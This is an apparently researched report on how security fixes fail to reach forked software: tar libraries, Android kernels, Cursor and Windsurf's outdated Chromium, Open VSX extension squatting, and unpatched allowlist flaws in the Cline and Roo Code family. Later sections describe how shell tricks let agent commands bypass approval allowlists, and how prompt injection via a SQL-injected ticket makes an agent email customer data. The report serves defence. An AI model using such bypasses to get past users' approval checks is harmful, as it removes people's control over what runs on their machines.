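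Tokio-tar was a fork of async-tar, and Edera's krata-tokio-tar descended from tokio-tar. The software company Astral maintained a further fork, astral-tokio-tar, which it used in its Python package manager, uv. Tokio-tar was the most popular of the four, with more than five million downloads, but its developers had apparently stopped maintaining it.

Edera found the flaw on 21 August 2025 and had patches a day later, but getting them to users took two months. Neither async-tar nor tokio-tar listed a security contact, so Edera had to track down the maintainers. It also contacted several large projects that used the library. It set a 60-day embargo so that the active forks could release their patches together. The patches for Edera's and Astral's forks came out on 21 October. The maintainer of async-tar wrote a separate patch.

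Nobody released a patched version of tokio-tar. RustSec's advisory for Rust developers, *tokio-tar parses PAX extended headers incorrectly, allows file smuggling*, lists "no patched versions", and OSV's copy recommends switching to another library. A lack of information doesn't seem to explain the missed fix, because Edera's timeline records a response from tokio-tar on 22 August, after which Edera shared the patch.

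Users therefore had to replace the library themselves. Those who moved to Astral's fork at least gained a team that still releases fixes. RustSec's *PAX Header Desynchronization in astral-tokio-tar* describes a similar flaw from 2026, which Astral fixed in version 0.6.1.

### Dormant forks and code that never runs

Most forks have no users, and a flaw in an unused copy harms nobody, so the 2.2 million figure is not a count of dangerous products. Only 1,364 of the roughly 1.7 million unpatched forks passed Lefeuvre and colleagues' test of popularity, and Zhu and colleagues kept fewer than one fork in a thousand.

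A fork can still have many users when its developers are inactive, as tokio-tar did. Lefeuvre and colleagues excluded archived forks and those without a commit since the start of 2023, which makes sense if the aim is to find maintainers who will answer. This filter would also exclude tokio-tar, which its owners have now archived. It removes many harmless copies, but also some forks whose users have no prospect of a fix.

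The sceptic could also point out that a fork may contain flawed code and never run it, or may lack some other piece that makes the code dangerous. There is good evidence for this:

- In the step from 1,040 pairs to 586, Lefeuvre and colleagues dropped 454 pairs because the fork no longer had some file that the fix changed.
- The maintainer of the Xperia fork told them that flaws specific to x86 processors don't affect it, even where the code is present, because the fork is for ARM processors.
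- Yi and colleagues' tool gave seven false alarms about forks that had never taken the flawed code. Dogecoin, for example, had a function that Bitcoin's developers removed as a fix, but not the later addition that made the function dangerous.
- One project that used tokio-tar, opa-wasm, was unaffected because it didn't use the part that unpacks files. Edera's own products contained a vulnerable fork and weren't exposed either.

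False alarms could lower the estimates substantially. In Lefeuvre and colleagues' sample, the audit upheld 69% of the alarms, and the maintainers who replied then confirmed 69% of those they were asked about. Those 13 responses may well not be typical, but if they are, a little under half of the 195 alarms were real flaws. That would still leave many unpatched flaws in 41 popular forks.

### Closed commercial forks

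This evidence doesn't show how often fixes fail to reach closed products such as Cursor. Lefeuvre and colleagues' method needs a fork's commit history, so outsiders can't apply it to closed code, though a company could apply it to its own. Zhu and colleagues studied only public GitHub projects. Companies might do better than these forks because they can pay people to apply fixes, or worse because outsiders can't read the code, notice a missing patch and submit it.

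Android phones are the closest measured comparison. Their kernel, the core of the operating system, starts as Linux. Google adapts it for Android, chipmakers such as Qualcomm adapt Google's version, and phone makers adapt the chipmaker's. All of these companies employ engineers. Phone makers often publish source code late or incomplete, but their firmware is easy to obtain.

*An Investigation of the Android Kernel Patch Ecosystem* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined phone firmware directly. The researchers compiled patched functions from public code, turned them into signatures and searched for those signatures in the phones' machine code. On nine kernels for which they also had source code, the method was right more than 96% of the time on average. They then checked more than 600 kernel images from over 20 phone models. Nearly half of the flaws stayed unpatched on phones for roughly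 200 days or more after the first public patch, and between 10% and 30% stayed unpatched for over a year. Fixes for more severe flaws did not reach phones noticeably faster.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the delay to companies not knowing which upstream changes were security fixes. A company that merges everything from upstream gets the fixes without recognising them, but it must resolve any conflicts with its own changes. Cherry-picking commits avoids most of that work but requires somebody to know which ones are security fixes.

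One flaw, CVE-2019-2215, shows both methods at work on the same phone. Linux developers fixed it on 1 February 2018, and Google copied the fix into its Android kernel five days later. Apparently nobody at Google realised how serious the flaw was. It had no CVE number then, and Google's security bulletin didn't mention it until October 2019. Qualcomm cherry-picked fixes for one of its Android 8 branches and never picked this one, so Samsung's Galaxy S8 remained vulnerable on that version. Qualcomm was still merging everything from Google into another branch, for Android 9, which had the fix by 7 March 2018. Galaxy S8 owners got the fix when they upgraded to Android 9, even though Samsung hadn't looked for it.

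Delays persist. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tracked the fixes for 17 Linux flaws that affect Android. The fixes took a median of 21.5 days to reach Google's monthly kernel branches, counting only the branches that received them. Including branches that were still waiting or had reached the end of support raised the median to at least 71.4 days. As before, leaving out missing fixes understates the delay, here by more than a factor of three.

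Fixes took longer to reach Google's own Pixel phones, with a median of 181 days after the upstream fix, based on only eight cases. Nine more were still open when the study ended. In four of the eight, the phone got the fix only by moving to a different kernel branch, and the old branch never received it. Shehada and Qian point out that a phone can therefore get regular kernel updates and still miss a particular fix. Similarly, a code editor's regular updates don't prove that it has every upstream fix.

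The number of days is much less transferable. Phone makers have to fit each kernel to particular hardware, while the maker of a code editor can release a new version online as soon as it is ready. These studies also looked mainly at changes to source code and build files, so they don't measure how often a fork loses a safe default setting, a filter on upstream's servers or a refusal that upstream trained into its model. For a closed agent product, an outsider has to test the shipped program for a known flaw or check the versions of the components inside it.

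## Editors built on VS Code: delayed patches and safeguards left behind

In 2025 OX Security, a company that sells security tools for software development, checked the version of the browser engine inside Cursor and Windsurf, then tried a known browser flaw on them. Both editors lacked fixes that VS Code already had. Other researchers found that the forks also lacked two of VS Code's protections. Microsoft's extension store had not come with the copied code, and Cursor had turned off the feature that protects people who open unfamiliar projects.

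### How a browser patch reaches a code editor

VS Code looks like an ordinary desktop program, but a web browser engine draws its windows. The engine comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. VS Code gets it through Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs with web technology. Anyone who forks VS Code ships Electron and Chromium too, so a fix for a Chromium flaw normally takes this route:

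1. Chromium's developers fix the flaw and release a new version.
2. Electron's developers build that version into an Electron release.
3. Microsoft moves VS Code to the new Electron, tests the result and releases it.
4. The fork's developers merge the new VS Code into their own code, test the result and release it.
5. The user installs the update.

The merge in step 4 gets harder the more a fork differs from VS Code. A fork that changed only the name and icon could take each release almost unchanged. Cursor and Windsurf have added chat panels, agents and autocomplete, so a programmer has to reconcile the two versions wherever Microsoft has changed the same code. Even a successful merge can cause problems. According to the Devin (2026) changelog, Windsurf moved to a much newer VS Code on 23 October 2025, and on 4 November its developers released fixes for slowness that the update had caused.

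A fork's developers can skip step 3 by adopting a new Electron version before Microsoft does, but then they have to find the bugs themselves. In a 2026 forum thread, *Please bump the underlying VS Code Extension API / Electron version*, a Cursor employee said that Cursor once jumped directly to Electron 42 and had to go back because of bugs in Electron itself. The employee said Cursor now deliberately follows VS Code's choice of Electron version because "upstream absorbs that risk first". This is a sensible way to avoid crashes, but it means Cursor usually gets a new browser engine after VS Code does.

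Microsoft has also sped up VS Code's releases. They used to come about once a month, but GitHub (2026) describes a weekly schedule. Fixes can now reach VS Code users sooner, while a fork's developers must merge more often or let the changes pile up. The same gap in version numbers also represents less time, so a fork ten versions behind would have been most of a year out of date in 2025 but only about ten weeks in late 2026.

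### What OX found in Cursor and Windsurf

OX began with CVE-2025-4609, a flaw that lets an attacker escape Chromium's sandbox, the restricted environment in which it runs web pages. The person who found it received $250,000. Chromium's developers had fixed the flaw in version 136 before the details became public on 11 August 2025. OX found the fix in current releases of VS Code and Microsoft's Edge browser, but Cursor and Windsurf still had Chromium 132. To exploit the flaw in either editor, an attacker would first need another flaw to take over the process that displays the page.

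In a follow-up, OX Security traced the old engine to an old copy of VS Code. Cursor and Windsurf both listed VS Code 1.99.3 as their base, four versions behind Microsoft's 1.103.2. OX was more concerned about Chromium, which was six major releases behind. The National Vulnerability Database listed at least 80 flaws in the Chromium version the two editors used. Four of these were in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used in practice, and Google had confirmed attacks using a fifth.

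By October 2025 the count had risen to at least 94. OX Security's *Forked and Forgotten* describes an attack using one of these flaws, CVE-2025-7656, a memory error in the part of Chromium that runs JavaScript. The victim follows a link that opens Cursor with a prepared prompt, and the prompt sends Cursor's built-in browser to a page that crashes it. The attack also worked against old versions of VS Code and the latest Windsurf, but not against the current VS Code, so both forks had missed a fix. This comparison is the strongest evidence in OX's research because it tests for the flaw instead of inferring it from a version number.

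OX's larger numbers are less reliable. It calls all 94 flaws "exploitable", but it tried only one and demonstrated only a crash. Not every published flaw is exploitable in an editor. Some concern browser features that an editor may never use, and others, like the sandbox escape, are useful only in combination with another flaw. OX conceded in the follow-up that a browser flaw might not apply to a desktop application. The other 93 are therefore possible missed fixes, and OX has a commercial reason to present them as exploitable.

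OX also estimated that 1.8 million developers were exposed. This is the combined number of Cursor and Windsurf users, not the number of people attacked. The estimate is plausible, since Koi put Cursor alone at more than a million daily users.

### The companies' replies and updates

OX wrote to both companies on 12 October 2025. Windsurf had not answered by the time OX published. Cursor replied that it considered "self-DOS" out of scope, meaning that its bug programme does not cover users who crash their own editor.

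After the findings drew attention, Cursor's security team gave a longer answer on the company's forum, in a thread that a user had titled *Fix your know 94 vulnerabilities you selfish devs*. The team acknowledged that Cursor's old version of Chromium had publicly known flaws and said it expected to ship fixes by the end of October. It said it had reviewed the flaws and found no way to attack Cursor without some action by the user. It argued that following a link alone would not silently cause harm, because Cursor asks for confirmation before installing an MCP connection from a link and, by default, before the agent uses the browser.

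OX had shown only a crash, as Cursor said. But the user who started the thread objected that Cursor, not OX, should work out how much damage a flaw could do, which seems fair. Proving that each of 94 flaws is harmless in Cursor would take a lot of work, most of which one update would make unnecessary. The confirmation steps are also a weak substitute for a patch, because people readily approve such requests. Another user wrote that their employer had banned Cursor because of its response.

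Windsurf, which had not replied to OX, updated first, with a 23 October release that had VS Code 1.105.0 and Chromium 138. A Cursor build from 20 October still had Chromium 132. Komodo's *Patch the Browser you Code in* (2025), a post by another security company, notes that Cursor announced version 2.0 on 29 October without mentioning a new engine, and that users were still posting screenshots of the old engine between 28 and 30 October. If Cursor met its deadline, it did so at the last moment. Cursor's builds had Chromium 138 by 5 December.

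Those updates delivered the missing fixes late. After details of the sandbox escape became public, Windsurf's users waited at least ten weeks for the fix, and Cursor's users waited at least eleven. The full delays were longer because Chromium's developers had released the fix before the details were public.

Devin's changelog records that Windsurf moved to a newer version of VS Code four times between 2 April and 3 June 2025, then not at all for 142 days. In the middle of that gap, Google hired Windsurf's leaders and Cognition bought the company. The upheaval may have delayed the updates, but Cursor had the same outdated engine without going through such a sale.

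### How far behind the editors are in 2026

Cursor has no public schedule for these updates, but users often copy its version details into forum posts. The table combines those details with the dates in Devin's changelog. The earliest Cursor entry comes from *How does Cursor track with Visual Studio Code releases?*, posted by a user waiting for a feature in VS Code 1.100. The early 2026 entry comes from *What's Cursor's policy on keeping Chromium/Electron versions current?*, where a user noted that Chrome had reached version 144.

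| Date | Product | VS Code version | Browser engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2025 | Cursor | 1.96.2 | Chromium 132 |
| 20 October 2025 | Cursor | 1.99.3 | Chromium 132 |
| 23 October 2025 | Windsurf | 1.105.0 | Chromium 138 |
| 5 December 2025 | Cursor | 1.105.1 | Chromium 138 |
| Early 2026 | Cursor | Not given | Chromium 142 |
| 25 February 2026 | Windsurf | 1.108 | Not given |
| July 2026 | Cursor | 1.128 | Chromium 144 |
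| 29 July 2026 | Devin Desktop | 1.126 | Not given |
| 13 October 2026 | Cursor | 1.128 | Not given |
| 8 November 2026 | Devin Desktop | 1.141.2 | Electron 43 |

In July 2026 the newest Electron contained Chromium 150, so Cursor was again six major versions behind. This comparison is a little unfair to Cursor, because VS Code was itself only moving to Electron 42 at the time. Each new Electron in these records advances Chromium by two versions, so Electron 42 would contain Chromium 148. By that estimate, Cursor was four versions behind the engine VS Code was about to adopt.

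In July, Cursor was on a newer version of VS Code than Devin Desktop, but it then stopped updating. On 13 October a user noted that Cursor was still on VS Code 1.128, and a Cursor employee later replied that nothing had changed and declined to give a date for the next update. Devin Desktop reached 1.141.2 on 8 November. Four days later its developers moved to a newer Electron 43 release with more Chromium security fixes, without waiting for another VS Code merge.

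Cursor's staff say they continuously backport upstream's security fixes, so these gaps do not prove that Cursor is missing any. If the staff catch all the important ones, Cursor could be safe despite its old version number. Devin Desktop's developers have released at least one fix separately in this way, closing a hole in Restricted Mode (CVE-2026-81376) on 16 September, almost eight weeks before they moved to a newer VS Code.

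Outsiders can't easily check Cursor's claim because its source code is closed. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-81379* (2026) is a possible test case. The record, published on 8 September, describes a flaw that lets an attacker bypass a security feature in every VS Code version before 1.136.2. Five weeks later, Cursor was built on VS Code 1.128. It was missing the fix unless its developers had backported the patch or written their own, but somebody would have to try the flaw on Cursor to find out.

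### Recommended extensions that nobody owned

Updating Chromium doesn't restore protections that were never in VS Code's code. The most important is Microsoft's extension store. Most forks instead use Open VSX, which has separate accounts and its own list of who owns each name.

VS Code has a built-in list of extensions that it can recommend when a user opens a certain kind of file or has a certain program installed. For example, if the database program PostgreSQL is installed, the editor suggests an extension for working with it. The list identifies each extension only by publisher and extension name. In VS Code, those names lead to the real publisher's extension in Microsoft's store.

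The forks inherited the list, but some of the publishers on it had never registered on Open VSX. Anyone could register one of those publishers' names there and upload an extension under it, which the editor would then recommend to its users. Extensions have broad access to the user's machine, so a malicious one could steal passwords and source code.

Koi found the problem in November 2025. Its researchers claimed six of the names to keep them from attackers, and uploaded empty extensions described as placeholders. More than 1,000 developers installed them anyway, including over 500 who installed the PostgreSQL one. The Hacker News (2026) lists the affected products as Cursor, Windsurf, Google's Antigravity and Trae, another AI editor forked from VS Code.

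The forks had the same list as VS Code but not the safeguard, which depended on who owned the names in Microsoft's store. The attack could therefore work only in the forks.

Cursor fixed its recommendations on 1 December, a week after Koi's report. Google removed 13 extensions from Antigravity's list on 26 December. Koi pointed out that others remained, and Google marked the problem as fixed on 1 January 2026. Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks* says Windsurf also fixed the flaw, but Koi reported it to Windsurf and never heard back. Koi's account is first-hand, so Windsurf's fix remains unconfirmed. Koi's timeline lists no report to Trae's maker and no fix from it.

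The Eclipse Foundation's work on the registry mattered more for users of those two products. It worked with Koi to check the remaining names on the editors' lists, and it removed contributors who had no official connection to the extensions. Outsiders could no longer claim the recommended names, which protected users of every editor that uses Open VSX, including any whose maker had done nothing.

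The repair did not cover the many extensions that VS Code never recommends. Pluto Security showed in July 2026 that importing extensions from VS Code led to the same problem. Its researchers chose an extension with about 115,000 installs in Microsoft's store, whose author had never published it on Open VSX, and uploaded a harmless substitute there under its name. When they imported the extension into Cursor, Cursor installed the substitute instead of the original. The substitute was downloaded 288 times in six days.

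Someone else had already claimed names on a much larger scale. Pluto found 150 popular extensions republished on Open VSX from throwaway accounts, many of them altered to start whenever the editor does. The genuine versions had more than 46 million installs in Microsoft's store, though that figure is a poor guide to how many people got the copies. None of the copies contained malicious code when Pluto examined them, but the editors update imported extensions automatically by default, so the account owners could have added some in a later update.

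Open VSX's website displays a warning when an extension's uploader is not a verified owner of the name. Few people would see it, because they install extensions from inside the editor. Cursor and Devin Desktop imported the extensions without a prompt. Kiro, another fork that Pluto tested, displayed a prompt to confirm that the user trusted the publisher, but the prompt showed the familiar name instead of the account that had uploaded the file. Open VSX removed the 150 extensions after Pluto reported them. Pluto had also told the editors' makers and was still waiting for their responses when it published.

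Devin Desktop's developers have built partial replacements for the safeguards in Microsoft's store. Since April 2026, the editor has supported extension blocklists from a server, so its maker can block a bad extension without releasing a new version. Since October, business customers have been able to limit installation to a store they choose. Neither measure identifies the real author of an extension on Open VSX, so an unfamiliar impostor could still get through.

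### Cursor's workspace trust setting

Unlike the extension store, workspace trust is part of Cursor's code, but Cursor ships with it turned off. The setting matters most for tasks, which are commands saved in a project, because a project can mark a task to run as soon as somebody opens its folder. Oasis Security used such a task to run code from a malicious project in Cursor.

That code would have the same access as the developer who opened the folder. Oasis pointed out that developers' laptops often hold keys to cloud services and to the systems that build and release a company's software, so an attack could spread beyond one machine. It advised Cursor users to turn workspace trust on, stop tasks from running automatically and open unknown projects in a disposable environment.

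By October 2025, Cursor was saying that it left the setting off by default because restricted mode breaks AI features. The setting was still off by default in the September 2026 documentation, though companies can enforce it on all their machines.

Cursor's explanation is true but not very persuasive. It explains why people would not want to work in Restricted Mode, but not why the editor can't first prompt them to trust the folder. VS Code's Restricted Mode disables AI agents too, but only until the user trusts the folder. Devin Desktop's developers accepted that limitation in July 2026, when they disabled agents in Restricted Mode, and in August they added a warning and a button for trusting the folder. Cursor's own command-line agent also prompts for trust, as a user noted in *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*.

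A better argument for the default is that many people would dismiss a trust prompt without thinking. The user who wrote about the command-line agent wanted a way to trust every folder in their home directory automatically. Even so, a prompt would give careful users a chance to stop code that now runs silently.

Cursor leaves workspace trust off by default, which is both an undone fix and an accepted risk. The default came up again in 2026, when the security company Mindgard reported that Cursor on Windows could run a malicious program placed in a project under Git's name. In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, Cursor called the issue out of scope for its bug bounty programme and said that customers decide which projects to open and can turn on workspace trust if they expect malicious ones. Cursor did apologise for not replying to the researcher promptly.

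In August 2026 Cursor fixed that flaw anyway, in version 3.13.25, by changing how the editor finds Git. The fix protects users who haven't turned on workspace trust, but it covers only one way for a project to run code. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a Cursor employee still called workspace trust "the broader control" for untrusted projects, which most users will have only if they turn it on.

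## Forks of forks, abandoned projects and changed names: the Cline and Roo Code family

Cline, Roo Code and Kilo Code are open source, so outsiders can follow a flaw through their code more easily than through Cursor's. In this family, the software that enforces the user's allowlist has repeatedly misread a permitted command and let another one through with it. Roo Code's developers fixed three such flaws in 2025. In 2026, five products, including Roo Code, got new CVE records for similar flaws. Roo Code's makers stopped supporting it that May.

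### How an allowlist check misreads a command

A shell is the program that interprets typed commands. Linux computers usually have bash, Macs have zsh, and Windows has PowerShell and the older CMD. Once a user has turned on automatic approval, an agent product handles a command roughly like this:

1. The model requests a command, in the form of text.
2. The harness works out from the text which commands the shell would run.
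3. The harness compares those commands with the allowlist.
4. If all of them are on the list, the harness passes the text to the shell without asking the user.
5. The shell interprets the text by its own rules and runs whatever it finds.

The flaw arises when steps 2 and 5 produce different results. Shells offer many ways to chain or nest commands. If the harness doesn't detect one, an attacker can use it to attach a forbidden command to a permitted one. Each shell also has its own grammar, so a check that works for bash may fail on Windows.

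| Published | Product | Record | What the check misread | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | Roo Code | CVE-2025-54377 | Line breaks | 3.23.19 |
| 5 September 2025 | Roo Code | CVE-2025-58370 | Parameter expansion in bash, which inserts stored values into a command | 3.26.0 |
| 21 November 2025 | Roo Code | CVE-2025-65946 | Commands for zsh | 3.26.7 |
| 27 March 2026 | CodeRider-Kilo | CVE-2026-30302 | Escape characters in Windows CMD | None listed |
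| 30 March 2026 | Syntx | CVE-2026-30305 | Command substitution, which runs one command inside another | None listed |
| 30 March 2026 | Roo Code | CVE-2026-30307 | Command substitution | None listed |
| 31 March 2026 | Ridvay Code | CVE-2026-30314 | Command substitution | None listed |
| 2026 | DSAI-Cline | CVE-2026-30313 | Line breaks in PowerShell | None listed |

Roo Code's 2025 fixes were narrow. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-54377* (2025), the check might look at only the first line of a command and approve the lines below it as well. Roo Code's developers changed the check to split the text at every line break and examine each line separately, as SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-54377* describes. Parameter expansion can hide a command within a single line, so it needed a separate fix, listed in OSV's *CVE-2025-58370* (2025). The zsh flaw in OSV's *CVE-2025-65946* (2025) needed a third. A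 fork whose developers took only the first fix, from July, would still have had the other two flaws.

The severity scores are hard to compare. CISA, the US government's cyber security agency, scored the Syntx flaw 9.8 out of 10 and rated an attack as simple to carry out. Roo Code's maintainer rated an attack on the September 2025 flaw as complex because, according to mrubens's *Potential Remote Code Execution via Bash Parameter Expansion and Indirect Reference* (2025), the attacker needs a successful prompt injection and a user who has turned on automatic approval, which is off by default. The maintainer's rating seems more accurate, although the users who turn on automatic approval are the ones who rely on the allowlist.

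### Who copied from whom

Ridvay Code has the clearest ancestry of the four less familiar products. Its maker announced at launch that it was built on Roo Code, "which itself is based on Cline" (Tom-G, 2025, *Show HN*), so it is a fork of a fork. The post also supports Roo Code's descent from Cline, for which the main evidence was an old identifier.

DSAI-Cline probably comes from Cline, given its name and that releasealert.dev's *CVE-2026-30313* links the flaw to a GitHub project with Cline's description. CodeRider-Kilo is a product of JiHu GitLab, a Chinese company, and its name suggests that it is based on Kilo Code. CodeRider advertises features that Kilo Code also has, such as a debug mode and parallel agents, but doesn't mention being based on another product.

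Syntx is proprietary. Its title in Microsoft's extension store includes the phrase "Cline/Roo Features combined", according to ClaudSkills' *Syntx Agentic Workforce*. That could mean copied code or just a similar set of features.

The CVE records are weaker evidence than they first seem. The Roo Code and Ridvay Code records both mention Syntx, but apparently because somebody wrote a description of the Syntx flaw and adapted it for the other products with a careless find-and-replace. The original Syntx text, in MITRE's *CVE-2026-30305* (2026), describes a check that overlooks the shell's "command substitution syntax". MITRE's *CVE-2026-30307*, the Roo Code record, has almost the same text with "Roo Code" in place of the word "syntax", and later names Syntx as the product that approves the harmful command. The Ridvay Code record, as reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-30314* (2026), has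 both mistakes too, with "Ridvay Code" in place of "syntax".

The shared text in these records does not prove that the products share code. The Syntx and Roo Code records both link to reports in one GitHub repository, and releasealert.dev's *Secsys-FDU/LLM-Tool-Calling-CVEs* lists the Ridvay Code flaw under the same repository. Researchers who try one attack on many agents will write similar reports whether or not the agents are related. For Ridvay Code, the maker's statement is much better evidence of shared code.

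The reused text is also a reason to doubt the Roo Code record. Shodan's *CVE-2026-30307* lists Roo Code versions up to 3.46.1 as vulnerable, which would mean the flaw survived all three of the 2025 fixes. But a later record, NVD's *CVE-2026-63108* (2026), describes a check in version 3.54.0 that extracts command substitutions and looks for dangerous ones. Either Roo Code's developers added this check between those versions, or the earlier record, from March, was wrong about Roo Code. Testing version 3.46.1 could settle the question.

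### Missed fixes or new flaws

None of the 2026 records demonstrates a missed fix.

DSAI-Cline comes closest to being a case of a lost safety fix, because its check overlooked line breaks months after Roo Code's developers had fixed the same kind of mistake. But if DSAI-Cline descends from Cline, it is Roo Code's sibling and would get the fix only if Cline's developers adopted it first or DSAI-Cline's developers went looking for it. Zhu and colleagues found many fixes that had failed to spread between siblings in this way. The two flaws also differ, since DSAI-Cline's involves PowerShell and its check already caught command substitution.

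Ridvay Code launched in May 2025, before any of Roo Code's three fixes, so it may well have started with all three flaws. Nobody has published a test of whether it took the 2025 fixes. Its 2026 record concerns a different flaw, and no record lists an upstream fix for it. If the Roo Code record is accurate, upstream hadn't fixed that flaw either.

CodeRider-Kilo's flaw is also different from the ones Roo Code's developers fixed. According to vuln.today's *CVE-2026-30302* (2026), the product used a library made for Unix shells to interpret commands that Windows CMD would run. The mistake could have come from Kilo Code or from CodeRider's own developers. Syntx has no confirmed upstream project to compare it with.

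Similar flaws are weak evidence of shared code because unrelated teams make the same mistake. Neither Cursor nor Claude Code descends from Cline, but both had similar flaws. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes an allowlist flaw in Cursor, from version 1.3.4 until version 2.0, that involved another feature of bash and zsh. OSV's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) reports a parsing error in Claude Code that let a command skip the approval prompt.

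The problem remains when a language model judges the commands instead. NVD's *CVE-2026-30308* (2026) covers HAI Build Code Generator, which can run any command that its model labels as safe. An attacker can use prompt injection to get a harmful command labelled as safe.

### Roo Code after the shutdown

Roo Code (2026) announced on 20 April that it was shutting down because its makers didn't believe code editors were the future of coding. It promised support until the repository closed on 15 May. Kilo counted the product's three million downloads as "three million developers" who needed a new agent. That number is surely too high, since one person can download an extension several times.

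Users got conflicting advice about where to go. The notice recommended Cline, but Kilo's migration guide told users that Roo had published no recommendation. The release notes for Roo Code 3.53.0, preserved in Project Awesome's *RooCode*, said that the plugin was "not going away" and that a community team would take it over in an "official handoff". By June the makers were pointing users to that team's fork, Zoo Code, or to Cline, according to Amplifying (2026).

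New flaws kept appearing after the repository closed. The first allowlist flaw, CVE-2026-63108, came 66 days later, on 20 July. It was in the check for command substitutions. The check temporarily replaced parameter expansions with placeholders, which hid any command nested inside them. Roo Code's developers had fixed a different problem with parameter expansion the previous September.

At least three more allowlist flaws followed, all of them in versions up to 3.54.0:

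- Lutra Security's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* (2026), published on 8 September, concerns a disagreement between the check and bash about where a comment begins.
- VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Command Pipe Operator* concerns a symbol for joining two commands that the check didn't recognise.
- CraftedSignal lists a fourth, CVE-2026-110202, in which redirecting a command's input or output defeated the check.

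None of these records lists a fix. NVD tagged the July flaw "Unsupported When Assigned", meaning the maker had already stopped supporting the product when the flaw received its CVE number. Users who see the tag at least know not to wait for an update. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-82537* instead tells users to check the vendor's advisory for a patch, though the vendor no longer supports the product.

Roo Code's makers confirmed their position when someone reported another set of problems. *CVE-2026-81835* (2026), from Spain's national cyber security institute, INCIBE, quotes them as calling Roo Code "a project we no longer support" and adding that "we don't encourage anyone to use it". The flaw involves Roo Code's trust in MCP connections and has a low severity score. The record locates the flaw in a file called "malicious_mcp_server.py", which sounds like part of the reporter's demonstration, not part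 of Roo Code.

These flaws have not been fixed, so they are not examples of lost fixes. But a fork of Roo Code can contain the same flaws, and its developers can no longer wait for an upstream fix.

### What Zoo Code and Kilo Code did

Zoo Code is the most direct successor, with a core team of former Roo Code contributors. SourcePulse's *Zoo-Code* records 3.54.1 as its first release as an independent extension. The later Roo Code flaws affect versions "through 3.54.0", which is where Roo Code's numbering ended. Zoo Code's higher number doesn't show whether its developers changed the allowlist check, but somebody comparing version numbers might conclude that 3.54.1 is safe.

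Zoo Code's release notes for version 3.55.0 list the merging of Roo Code's final changes, a new model provider and various small repairs, but no repairs to the check. This release came out around the time of the handover, before the July flaw was public, so its notes couldn't have mentioned that flaw. Zoo Code's team has promised to keep fixing bugs, but finding out whether it has fixed these would take a test of a current release.

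Kilo Code's current extension, rebuilt on OpenCode, replaces Roo Code's permission settings with rules that allow a command, deny it or require the user's approval. The rewritten program probably doesn't inherit Roo Code's specific flaws, but it could have similar ones. Kilo's sample settings allow every command that begins with "git" to run without approval. The safety of this setting depends on how well the program recognises a second command attached to the first, a check that failed in Roo Code.

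Kilo advises people who stay on the older 5.x version, which still contains Roo Code's code, to turn off automatic updates so that VS Code doesn't replace it. With updates off, those users won't get any patch Kilo might release for 5.x unless they install it themselves.

Anyone can check whether Kilo's developers adopted the 2025 fixes, because Kilo Code and Roo Code share part of their Git history and Tenable's entry for the July 2025 flaw links to the commit that fixed it. A programmer could apply Lefeuvre and colleagues' method to the 5.x history.

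The absence of a CVE record for Kilo Code would be weak evidence that it was unaffected. Mindgard's *Agent Instructions As Execution Paths* describes a different flaw, in which instructions in a project could lead Kilo's agent to run commands. Kilo acknowledged the report and asked Mindgard to post it publicly, and related changes appeared in the code. When Mindgard published, the flaw had no formal advisory or CVE number, and there was no clear statement that it was fully repaired.

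### Anthropic's example servers

Abandoned code can also spread without anyone launching a rival product. Anthropic published example MCP servers, small programs that connect an agent to an outside service, to show developers how to write their own. One connects an agent to SQLite, a widely used database program. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* reports that this server inserted its input directly into database commands. Anyone who controlled the input could therefore add their own commands, a flaw known as SQL injection.

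Besides damaging the database, an attacker can use the flaw to make an agent leak data. In Trend Micro's example, a company's agent helps answer support tickets. An attacker submits a ticket that uses the flaw to create a second ticket containing a prompt injection. The second ticket is already marked as open, so it skips the checks on new tickets. The agent reads the second ticket and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

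Anthropic archived the code on 29 May 2025, and Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June. Anthropic replied that the server was an archived demonstration and the flaw was "out of scope". It planned no patch, so this counts as an accepted risk.

Trend Micro emphasised that people had copied the code more than 5,000 times, but that figure is a poor measure of exposure. GitHub counts forks of a whole repository, and this one contained other servers besides the SQLite one. Many of the forks were probably unused. Trend Micro thinks many are probably in use at companies, but it doesn't identify any.

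Anthropic had a reasonable defence, because it had labelled the code as an example that was not for production use. Evidence from a sister project suggests that many people ignored the label. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examined Anthropic's example server for PostgreSQL, which was supposed to let agents read a database but not change it, and found that SQL injection got around the restriction. In August 2025, after Anthropic had stopped supporting the package, it still had 21,000 downloads a week from npm, the main registry for JavaScript software.

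The order of events was unusual:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic releases the server with the flaw |
| 27 November 2024 | A researcher reports the flaw |
| 1 April 2025 | Datadog independently reports it and supplies a patch |
| 9 April 2025 | Datadog sends the patch to Zed Industries, which maintains a fork and releases the fix that day |
| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic fixes its source code and archives the project |

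Zed's users had the fix 50 days before it appeared in Anthropic's source code. People who installed Anthropic's package never got it, because Anthropic didn't release a new version before archiving the project. As with tokio-tar, the actively maintained fork was the safer choice.

### How databases match flaws to products

A person who reads that a flaw affects Roo Code can guess that Zoo Code might have it too, but most scanning tools only compare an inventory of installed software with specific fields in a database. Those fields usually contain one of three things.

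The first is a standard product name, made up of a vendor, a product and a version. Shodan's entry for the March 2026 flaw lists hundreds of versions, all under the vendor "roocode" and the product "roo_code". A tool that found Ridvay Code or Zoo Code on a computer would get no match. It could even miss Roo Code itself, because the folder on a user's computer is named "rooveterinaryinc.roo-cline", unless someone has configured the tool to treat the two names as the same product.

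Other databases identify software by its package name in a registry such as npm. This works well for software that other programs install automatically, but a VS Code extension may not have a package name. *The command auto-approval module in CodeRider-Kilo* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) lists no package and gives the affected and patched versions as unknown. Vuln.today still advises users to "apply vendor patches immediately", although no patch is listed anywhere.

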